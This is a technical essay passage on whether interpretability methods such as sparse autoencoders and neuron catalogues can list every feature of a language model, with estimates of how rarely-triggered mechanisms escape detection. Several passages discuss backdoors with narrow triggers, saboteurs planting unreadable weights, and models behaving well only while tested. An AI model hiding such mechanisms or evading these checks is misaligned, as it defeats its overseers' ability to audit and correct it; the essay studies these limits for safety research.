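In the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) noted that Tigges and colleagues had measured sparsity in only one model, and repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token if its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three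 other families without mixture-of-experts layers, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. Larger models are therefore cleaner when measured by the share of neurons kept, but someone trying to follow what happens on a single token has more neurons to examine.

inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2% figure. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that runs on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Once it is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons compete on equal terms, the model needs about 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together.

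### What weak activations do to completeness

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range, which is also where the descriptions work best. Ignoring the activations in between is sensible when trying to understand a typical prediction, but a universal claim has to cover them too.

Many weak activations can have a strong effect together, since a thousand activations of 0.01 that push in the same direction add up to as much as one activation of 10. The small rise in loss shows that this doesn't matter much on average, but the average can hide rare cases. Suppose the model's loss is 2 per token, so a 2.9% rise is about 0.06. If weak activations were crucial to a forbidden behavior on one token in a million, and removing them changed the loss on that token by 10, the average would change by only 0.00001, which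 is too little to notice in a rise of 0.06.

This worry has a precedent in SoLU, an activation function Anthropic designed to discourage superposition. It made models perform worse until the researchers added a normalization step. They later suspected that this step helped partly because it let superposition be "smuggled through in smaller activations" (quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*). If something similar happens in current models, the same neurons could have clean strong activations and tangled weak ones.

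Developers could close the gap by deploying the reduced model itself, with its weak activations always set to zero. The list would then only have to cover what remains. They would have to accept somewhat worse performance and include the shared expert.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey developed a more practical version in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). The later version writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

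W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input lies along one direction, v, and writes the result along another direction, u. Training imposes three conditions. The pieces must add up to the original weights. The network's output on each input should stay the same when the pieces that supposedly don't matter for that input shrink by random amounts. As few pieces as possible should matter on each input.

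The first condition can rule out a list of the colored shapes from the previous section, even though the activations alone don't. Suppose the next layer reads blue, red, square and circle separately and sends each to its own output. An autoencoder may still prefer one entry for each of the four colored shapes. But the directions of these entries aren't independent, because blue square plus red circle equals blue circle plus red square. Pieces that read only those directions can therefore account for at most three of the layer's four independent operations, so they can't add up to its weights.

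The early results were mostly on toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the method to transformers. In a toy model whose algorithm was already known, they recovered the expected two-step circuit. In GPT-2 Small, they found pieces that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. This shows that the method can find meaningful parts of a real language model, but the result is far from a complete account of the model's parts. Cammarata reports interpretable neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

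### Three meanings of "complete"

No fixed number of dictionary entries makes the list complete. A developer can report how much of the activations a dictionary fails to reconstruct, but a statement such as "no entry represents X" applies only to that dictionary, with its particular size and training run.

Anyone who knows a network's architecture can list every neuron in its MLP layers, though attention heads need a separate account. Describing the neurons is the difficult part, because the descriptions would have to cover everything each neuron does, including when it is weakly active. Without such descriptions, "no neuron does X" means only that no neuron does X strongly on the text the researchers examined.

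A parameter decomposition can include the attention layers, and because its pieces add up to the weights, no mechanism can be missing from the list, though one can still be in the wrong piece. In the small network for absolute values, the extra neuron ReLU(x₃ − 5) never becomes active on the analysis data. The decomposition has to include that neuron's incoming weight, but could put it in the same piece as the incoming weight of the ordinary neuron ReLU(x₃). On the analysis data, this combined piece behaves just like one containing only the ordinary neuron's weight, so nothing in training would separate the two weights, and a description based on that data would cover only the harmless part.

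## Whether the list of features ever ends

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the size of a dictionary, which researchers choose, from the number of features in the model, which is unknown. If the model has a fixed and manageable number of features, larger dictionaries should eventually stop finding new ones.

### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* is still the best-known test of whether the list of features ends. The researchers trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and each autoencoder's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

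The researchers called an entry dead if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead entries made up 2% of the smallest dictionary, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with only about 12 million working entries. The researchers thought better training could reduce the number of dead entries, and they had direct evidence that features were missing, so the dead entries do not necessarily mean that the autoencoder was running out of features to find.

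The evidence came from sets of concepts whose members are easy to list, such as the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs, and dozens of streets in many of them. For each concept, the researchers gave Claude a short phrase naming it and took the five dictionary entries most active on the last token. A language model described what each entry responds to, and a person judged whether the description was specifically about that concept. Even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of the boroughs.

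Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it occurred in the text. The researchers checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of getting its own entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working entries. For the largest dictionary, that was a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion working entries.

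The reconstruction can still contain information that has no entry of its own. In the paper's example, entries for large cities that aren't capitals and for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but someone searching the list for New York City wouldn't find it.

### What a full list would cost

The researchers had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, and didn't know how they would know if they had found them all. They thought they were probably short by orders of magnitude. Finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computation than training the model had, which they said "won't be tenable".

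The compute needed for training is proportional to the number of dictionary entries multiplied by the number of training steps. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a feature to learn it, then a dictionary with twice as many entries also needs twice as much data, and therefore four times as much compute. Going from 12 million working entries to a billion would multiply the compute by about 7,000.

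Later measurements support the assumption about data, at least for small dictionaries. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B and varied the number of distinct activations while keeping the total amount of training fixed. A dictionary with 16,000 entries needed about 20 million distinct activations to get close to its best reconstruction. This number doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, reaching about 160 million for 128,000 entries. Reusing stored activations reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 but did not reduce the number of training steps.

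*Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests two ways to reduce the compute needed to find features. An autoencoder could run only part of its dictionary on each token, as mixture-of-experts models do with their neurons, or it could use gradients from the language model to learn rare features from fewer examples.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a dictionary of unlimited size might not give a meaningful count of features. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one entry for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each for something more specific. Counting entries therefore can't establish whether the model has one San Francisco feature or eleven. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their one-layer model and called it feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake entries with no close counterpart in the smallest,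 so some of the added entries divided old concepts more finely and others captured new ones.

Feature absorption is a different problem, in which an entry seems to stand for a general concept but fails to activate on some examples of it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an entry in a dictionary for the small model Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short". The model could still give the first letter of "short", and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still detect it.

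The information had moved to another entry, for the word "short". Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but it was about five times as active as the general entry usually was, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing it made the model worse at naming the letter. This effect mostly disappeared if the researchers took the "starts with S" component out of the entry's direction beforehand.

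This happens because of the sparsity penalty. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder can use two entries for it, or merge both directions into one entry and leave the general "starts with S" entry off. The penalty is lower for one entry than for two, just as it was lower for a single "blue square" entry than for separate color and shape entries. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only alongside another. They found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

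Absorption is worse than splitting for a safety check because it is harder to notice. Eleven entries about San Francisco are tedious to read, but a reader can see that they belong together. An entry labeled "deception" looks complete even if it fails to activate on one kind of deception. Enlarging the dictionary is the obvious way to find missing features, but it can also create more of these gaps in the entries researchers already have.

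### What the dictionaries leave out

If the unexplained remainder consisted only of features that nobody had found yet, a large enough dictionary would eventually remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They computed the error x − x̂ between each activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, then fitted a linear map to predict the error from x. An ordinary missing feature should be easy to predict this way, because its direction is still present in x.

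Roughly half of the error was predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. In the middle layers studied most closely, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size there across more than a tenfold range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active entries per token was fixed, though it fell somewhat in some other layers. Larger dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

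To see whether the unpredictable part was different in kind, Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part separately. The one trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. These fairly small differences only suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer undiscovered features. It still matters for the model's predictions, since putting it back into the activations repaired them roughly in proportion to its size.

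The experiments by Koriagin and colleagues show a similar leveling off. With the most training, their dictionaries of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 entries explained 65.3%, 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% of the variance. The curve they fitted to all their runs approaches a ceiling of 76%, but this ceiling depends on allowing about 32 active entries per token. Another type of autoencoder, with about 100 active entries, reached 76% with only 32,000 entries in its dictionary. So reconstruction may stop improving because the autoencoder has reached the limit of its settings, with about a quarter of the variance still unexplained, rather than because it has found every feature.

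### Features that curve

One possible reason a remainder persists is that some features aren't single directions. For example, a model might represent the month as a position on a circle, with December next to January. Researchers call such a feature a feature manifold. A dictionary of single directions can only approximate the circle, and adding more entries can always improve the approximation a little.

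Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. As the number of entries increased from 4 to 8 to 24, the autoencoder divided the circle into shorter arcs, and its loss kept falling slightly. For some higher-dimensional spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 entries. Since an autoencoder has a limited number of entries, using more of them for a common curved feature leaves fewer for rare features that have none.

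Their model of this trade-off makes two assumptions. The frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that frequencies fall quickly, and a small β means that extra entries on the same feature keep helping for a long time. The number of features found by the best dictionary with N entries then grows in one of two ways:

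- If α is smaller than β, it grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, it grows in proportion to N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent in the second case is 0.7, so ten times as many entries represent only five times as many features. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, but it took up so many entries that a dictionary with 100 million entries represented just 3 million features.

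Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave like this, and their results give reasons for doubt. When the points also varied in strength, as they probably do in real models, the autoencoders stopped at about two entries per dimension, which would be four for a circle. A finely divided curve would also produce many entries with nearly identical directions, but they found few of these in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B.

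They also measured how quickly the activation frequencies of entries fall with rank in two dictionaries, and got slopes of −0.74 and −0.57. They took these to mean that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, which is the harmless case. Neither interpretation is very reliable, though, because splitting and absorption distort the frequencies.

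There is better evidence that curvature makes activations harder to reconstruct. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 844 public autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In layers where the activations were more curved, enlarging the dictionary reduced the error more slowly. The researchers then made 150 artificial datasets to vary curvature and dimension separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained in the largest dictionary. Autoencoders reconstructed the completely flat datasets almost perfectly.

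The word "wall" in the title may be too strong. Only six of the 68 Gemma layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a minimum error, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether that minimum would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

### How slowly a list fills up

Even if every feature were a straight direction and no entry ever split, the list could take a very long time to complete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests a connection between its results and Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/r. If features follow this law exactly, the r-th most common feature has frequency c/r for some constant c, so about c/t features have a frequency above a threshold t. Including features that are ten times rarer therefore requires a list ten times as long.

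The results for Claude 3 Sonnet fit a pattern in which the r-th most common feature occurs about once in r tokens. If the model has a billion features, the average number present on a token is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000,000, or about 21.3. If the autoencoder finds features in order of frequency, its first N features miss about ln(1,000,000,000/N) of the features present on an average token.

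| Features listed | Rarest one listed occurs | Share of features missing | Missing features on an average token | Share of occurrences missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | once in a million tokens | 99.9% | 6.9 | 32% |
| 10 million | once in 10 million tokens | 99% | 4.6 | 22% |
| 100 million | once in 100 million tokens | 90% | 2.3 | 11% |

Each time the list grows tenfold, the share of occurrences it misses falls by the same 11 percentage points, while the compute needed for training might rise a hundredfold. The figures in the table also depend on the total number of features, which researchers can't determine from the part of the list they have. If the model had a trillion features instead of a billion, the list of 10 million would miss 41% of occurrences rather than 22%.

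The exact pattern of frequencies matters even more. If frequency fell as 1/r^1.5, a list of a million features would miss less than 0.1% of occurrences. If it fell as 1/r^0.74, the steeper of the two slopes that Michaud and colleagues measured, a list of 10 million out of a billion would miss about 70%. But the share of features missing from a list of a given length is the same in all of these cases, so a list that covers almost everything the model does on an average token can still omit nearly all of its features.

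### Whether the missing features matter

A single omission could make a claim about all of a model's features false, and a mechanism's frequency doesn't limit how much harm it can do. A feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would probably have no entry of its own in any of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, but a service that processes 100 billion tokens a day would encounter it about 100 times a day.

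One reply is that rare features are mostly narrow facts. The London test fits this, since a missing entry for a borough poses little safety risk. A general tendency to deceive people would presumably be active in many different conversations, making it common enough to appear even in a small dictionary. Some of the examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity* support this, as its entries for secrecy and sycophantic praise come from the smallest dictionary. But its example entries for treacherous turns, for biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and for developing biological weapons all come from the largest. The paper doesn't report whether the smaller dictionaries had equivalents.

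The reply is plausible for broad tendencies, but less so for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. The trigger could be a date, a name or a password, the kind of narrow fact that a dictionary leaves out. Researchers can look for rare features in a chosen area, and *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialized autoencoders for rare concepts. But the researchers have to decide which areas to search, so they can no longer hope to catch "unknown unknowns".

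A developer could still make a more limited claim, for example that researchers have examined nearly every concept that occurs more than once in a million tokens. Tests like the one on London boroughs could support such a claim by measuring how many known concepts of each frequency have entries. They would provide much less evidence about features that people have no names for, because a tester can't put those on the list of concepts to check.

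## Mechanisms that the analysis data never activates

A larger dictionary might capture features that are rare in the analysis data, but no dictionary of any size can contain a mechanism that stays inactive throughout that data, like the extra neuron ReLU(x₃ − 5) in the small network for absolute values. Catalogues of neurons have a related problem, because researchers usually describe a neuron by looking at the text that activates it most, and the description may only hold for that kind of text.

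### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the language model BERT on sentences from four collections and looked at the ten that most activated each neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded to sentences that began with a date. In novels, it responded to people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

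Annotators agreed that 80% of the sets of top sentences had a pattern, compared with 14% of sets chosen at random. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in activation space also looked meaningful 82% of the time, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that the model uses a direction. The researchers' main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each collection occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and similar to each other.

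Some meanings were consistent across the text collections. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% did so in all four, but that is far more than chance would produce. The "neurons" in this study were entries in BERT's final vector for a whole sentence, rather than the MLP neurons in more recent catalogues. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that consistent behavior is stronger evidence when the text comes from several sources, but accepts that the illusion could still occur.

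### Two dictionaries and one refusal

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can compute a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether two autoencoders for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat had captured the model's refusal direction. Both had 32,768 entries and the same settings, but one trained on 400 million tokens of web text and the other on 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations. It took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to reconstruct the refusal direction better than a single entry from the chat dictionary did. The chat entry was active mostly at the end of harmful requests, while the closest entry in the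 web-text dictionary often responded to words like "bomb" and seemed to represent harm in general.

The usual quality measure, the share of variance explained, barely reflected this. On chat data, the web-text autoencoder explained 75% of the variance and the chat autoencoder 81%. The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An autoencoder trained on chat data with the base model, the version before chat training, captured the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model.

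Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the dictionary to include an entry for them. They trained only one autoencoder on each dataset, so some of the gap could come from the random seed. The refusal direction is also an imperfect standard, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several distinct directions related to refusal. A dictionary could capture one of them and miss the rest.

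### Other tests on unfamiliar data

Even when a dictionary has the right entry, a search with the wrong text can fail to find it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for entries in Gemma 2 dictionaries that indicate whether a question is answerable. The best entries were right about 80% of the time on questions like those used in the search. Several also worked on equations but did badly on yes-or-no questions. The researchers later found different entries that worked well on the yes-or-no questions. Ordinary probes had similar trouble. They were 90% accurate on familiar questions but did poorly on questions about celebrities.

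An experiment on an image model gives a rough idea of how well an autoencoder works outside its training data. In *SAeUron* (2025), researchers trained an autoencoder on 25 of 50 artistic styles and used its entries to stop the model from producing a chosen style. This worked 99.76% of the time for styles in the training data and 51% for the others. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that some autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images well. But *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't guarantee how entries behave outside the training data.

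Researchers could instead use the model's own writing as analysis data. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) had models generate text from an empty prompt. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders with different seeds shared 29% of their entries when trained on this text, but only 13% when trained on a set of instructions unlike anything the model had learned from. But in other models, ordinary web text mostly did slightly better than the models' own writing. Text that a model writes unprompted is also unlikely to include much of what a hostile user might type.

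In a post about the neuron experiments of Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters argued that how easy a network looks to interpret depends on the text researchers choose. These results support that argument. testingthewaters called for tests on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts and jailbreaks, and suggested judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does. The post reports no experiments of its own, so the neuron descriptions might pass these tests, but success on ordinary text is little evidence that they would.

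### The chance of missing a mechanism

Suppose a mechanism activates on one input in N, and researchers examine n inputs picked independently at random. Each input fails to activate the mechanism with probability 1 − 1/N, so the probability that none of them activates it is (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/N) for large N.

| Inputs examined | Chance of missing a one-in-a-billion mechanism | Chance of missing a one-in-100-billion mechanism |
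|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 37% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 5% | 97% |
| 10 billion | 0.005% | 90% |

The same formula gives the bound of about three in a million after a million clean tests. A rate p is plausible at the 95% level if (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05, so p can be as high as −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

Ruling out even one activation requires far more data. If a developer wants at most a 1% chance that the mechanism is ever active over M inputs in deployment, its rate has to be below about 0.01/M. Setting 3/n equal to this gives n = 300 × M, so the developer would have to examine 300 times as many inputs as the model will ever receive.

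Even these figures are optimistic, because tokens from the same document aren't independent, and an autoencoder needs many examples of a feature to learn an entry for it. Someone who plants a hidden mechanism can also choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary text, so analyzing more of that text won't reveal the mechanism.

### Weights, synthetic inputs and base models

Researchers could avoid the problem by reading mechanisms directly from the weights, but parameter decomposition, which attempts this, still relies on data to decide which weights belong together. There may also be a theoretical obstacle, since most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concludes that analyzing a finished network would be hopeless in the worst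 case, and that researchers should record its structure as it forms during training. A saboteur might produce weights this hard to read, even if ordinary training never does.

Another approach is to construct inputs that activate a part of the network, instead of waiting for them to appear in the data. Tigges and colleagues did this with text written from neuron descriptions, but that requires knowing roughly what the neuron responds to. A search guided by gradients doesn't need a description, but it can also fail. For example, if a network computed a secure cryptographic hash, finding an input that produces a particular output would be infeasible.

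If the concern is a mechanism added in fine-tuning, researchers can compare the model with its base version. This narrows the search, but it can't reveal a mechanism that the base model already had, and comparing activations still requires inputs that trigger the difference. The two models' lists of features could also look almost the same even though the models behave differently. Kissane and colleagues' dictionary for the base model already had an entry fairly close to the chat model's refusal direction, which suggests that chat training works partly by changing when existing features become active.

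### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Researchers might also be able to estimate how likely a rare output is without seeing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight artificial kinds of input, such as random hexadecimal characters. An output counted as rare if the model seldom made that token its top prediction. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion runs per input type. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

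Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare output by drawing inputs from an altered distribution in which the output is more common, then correcting for the change. Suppose the model produces the output only when the last input token is "zebra", which happens once in a million inputs. If researchers raise the frequency of "zebra" to one half, about 500 of 1,000 samples will produce the output. Each of these is weighted by 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002, so the average over all 1,000 samples is about one in a million, which is the true probability. In practice, researchers don't know which token triggers the output, so they use gradients to find tokens that make it more likely.

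Activation extrapolation doesn't need an example of the event. The best version splits the final activations on each input into two uncorrelated components, then combines every first component with every second one. This turns 65,536 real activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that produce the token. Activation extrapolation and importance sampling both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate.

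*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same benchmark and found that importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input for the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the event into stages, so that six stages, each with a 10% chance, give a probability of one in a million. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Overestimates are usually safer than underestimates, but too many false alarms would make a check useless.

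Other researchers have estimated the rates of rare behaviors in much larger models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. They made the prompts by converting random numbers into tokens, and warn that the results are not deployment rates. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a given prompt gets a harmful answer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to large deployments, assuming future queries resemble past ones. None of these methods covers a trigger that lies outside the chosen prompts.

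Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability. This could in principle expose a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. But if the distribution picks each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, a given 20-token prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, while their experiments went no lower than 10⁻⁹. The definition of a catastrophe would also have to be strict enough that random prompts almost never trigger one by accident.

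### Estimates without samples

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how knowing a network's structure could help researchers estimate tiny probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers who know this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately and multiply the results, which takes about 3 million samples instead of 10¹⁸.

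The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one input in 10 million contains a trigger that makes all three true at once, the real probability is at least 10⁻⁷, or 100 billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would probably not include the trigger. The center therefore wants to derive independence from an explanation of the network, rather than infer it from the absence of a correlation in the samples. Unlike a feature catalogue, this explanation would be meant for an algorithm, and it could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

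So far this works for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a known input distribution and calculate how each layer changes the averages, correlations and more complicated statistics of the activations. In random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. This accuracy isn't guaranteed for trained networks, whose weights have structure that random weights lack.

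It also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which nobody has for the questions people ask a chatbot. The Alignment Research Center's overview proposes learning that description from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped a model's weights to fool its developers, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way. That seems reasonable for ordinary users, but not for an attacker who chooses prompts because they are unlike the samples.

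## Attempts to describe whole networks

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, so nobody has been able to test the whole argument on one. But several groups have tried to describe every neuron in a model, or to build a dictionary of features for a model or one of its layers. How much of the network they covered depends heavily on how they measured coverage.

### Every neuron in GPT-2 XL

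In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI released a description of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (*Language models can explain neurons in language models*). The model has 307,200 MLP neurons, too many for people to describe by hand, so they used GPT-4 to write the descriptions. They scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations, as Cunningham and colleagues later did for dictionary entries.

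Most descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Descriptions written by human contractors also scored poorly, so a better writer alone might not have helped much.

Even a description with a high score can be wrong. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) discusses a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that predicts activity on every "stop" gets a high score, although it wrongly predicts activity on "bus stop". The score depends mostly on recall, the share of real activations that a description predicts, and less on precision, the share of predicted activations that are real. Such errors can make a catalogue look more complete than it is.

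In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues checked the GPT-2 XL catalogue. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing a neuron's activation had little or none of the effect on the model's behavior that the neuron's description implied.

### A one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer with an MLP. They called it perhaps the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand", and hoped that a fairly small dictionary might cover all of its features.

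One of the researchers scored a sample of neurons and dictionary entries by hand, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median dictionary entry scored 12.

A few entries allowed a more exact test. Arabic script uses known ranges of characters, so Bricken and colleagues could compute how likely each token was to be Arabic and compare this with the activity of the Arabic entry. The correlation was 0.74. When the entry was barely active, only 25% of the tokens were Arabic. The entry also failed to activate on some examples of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic entry was active instead. The researchers had picked this entry because it was easy to test. They had no comparable test for most other entries, such as the one for text about fantasy games.

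The researchers replaced the MLP layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction to measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured. The main dictionary, with 4,096 entries, kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP layer provides, and the largest, with 131,072 entries, kept 94.5%. These figures measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the layer, not how well its entries are described, because an entry contributes to the reconstruction whether or not anyone can interpret it.

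### Sixteen million entries for GPT-4

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million entries on one layer of GPT-4, about five sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the entries were dead, compared with 65% in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers trained it on 40 billion tokens in 64-token passages, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

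Having GPT-4 check the precision of descriptions would have been extremely expensive, so the researchers tried a cheaper method on dictionaries for GPT-2 Small. A program took passages that activated a dictionary entry, cut each one to the shortest ending that still activated the entry, and tested which of the remaining tokens could be replaced. It then described the entry as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. This worked well for some entries and badly for others. The patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56 in one example, but both were around 0.05 in another.

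They then used the patterns to predict the activation of each entry, rebuilt the layer's activations from these predictions, and measured GPT-2 Small's loss when it ran on the rebuilt activations. This test is closer than the usual one to what enumerative safety requires, because whatever the descriptions leave out is also missing from the model's computation. The patterns did better than an account based only on pairs of neighboring tokens, which is a weak baseline for a language model, although token patterns are also a very limited kind of description.

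For GPT-4, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. By the usual measure, this kept 98.2% of the model's performance, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. They also found that many randomly chosen passages that activated an entry didn't fit a single meaning, especially for GPT-4.

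### From lost performance to training compute

Both figures for GPT-4 describe the same experiment. The usual measure is a linear score:

score = (loss with the layer removed − loss with the dictionary) / (loss with the layer removed − original loss)

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 per token, which rises to 12 when researchers set the whole residual stream at one layer to zero. Suppose also that the loss falls by about 11% each time developers train with ten times as much compute. The two measures then compare as follows:

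| Loss with the dictionary in place | Linear score | Training compute that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.24 | 98% | 10% |
| 2.52 | 95% | 1% |
| 2.83 | 92% | 0.1% |

The linear score is generous because its zero point is a broken model. A loss of 12 is worse than guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of about 10.8. Even a small model that has learned common words and some grammar gets most of the way from 12 to 2. The remaining improvement in loss is small, but it took nearly all of the compute and includes much of what makes a large model more capable than a small one.

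The score also depends on what is removed. Bricken and colleagues removed only the MLP layer and left the attention layer working, so their zero point was much closer to the original model. Their 79% therefore doesn't mean their dictionary was worse than the one for GPT-4.

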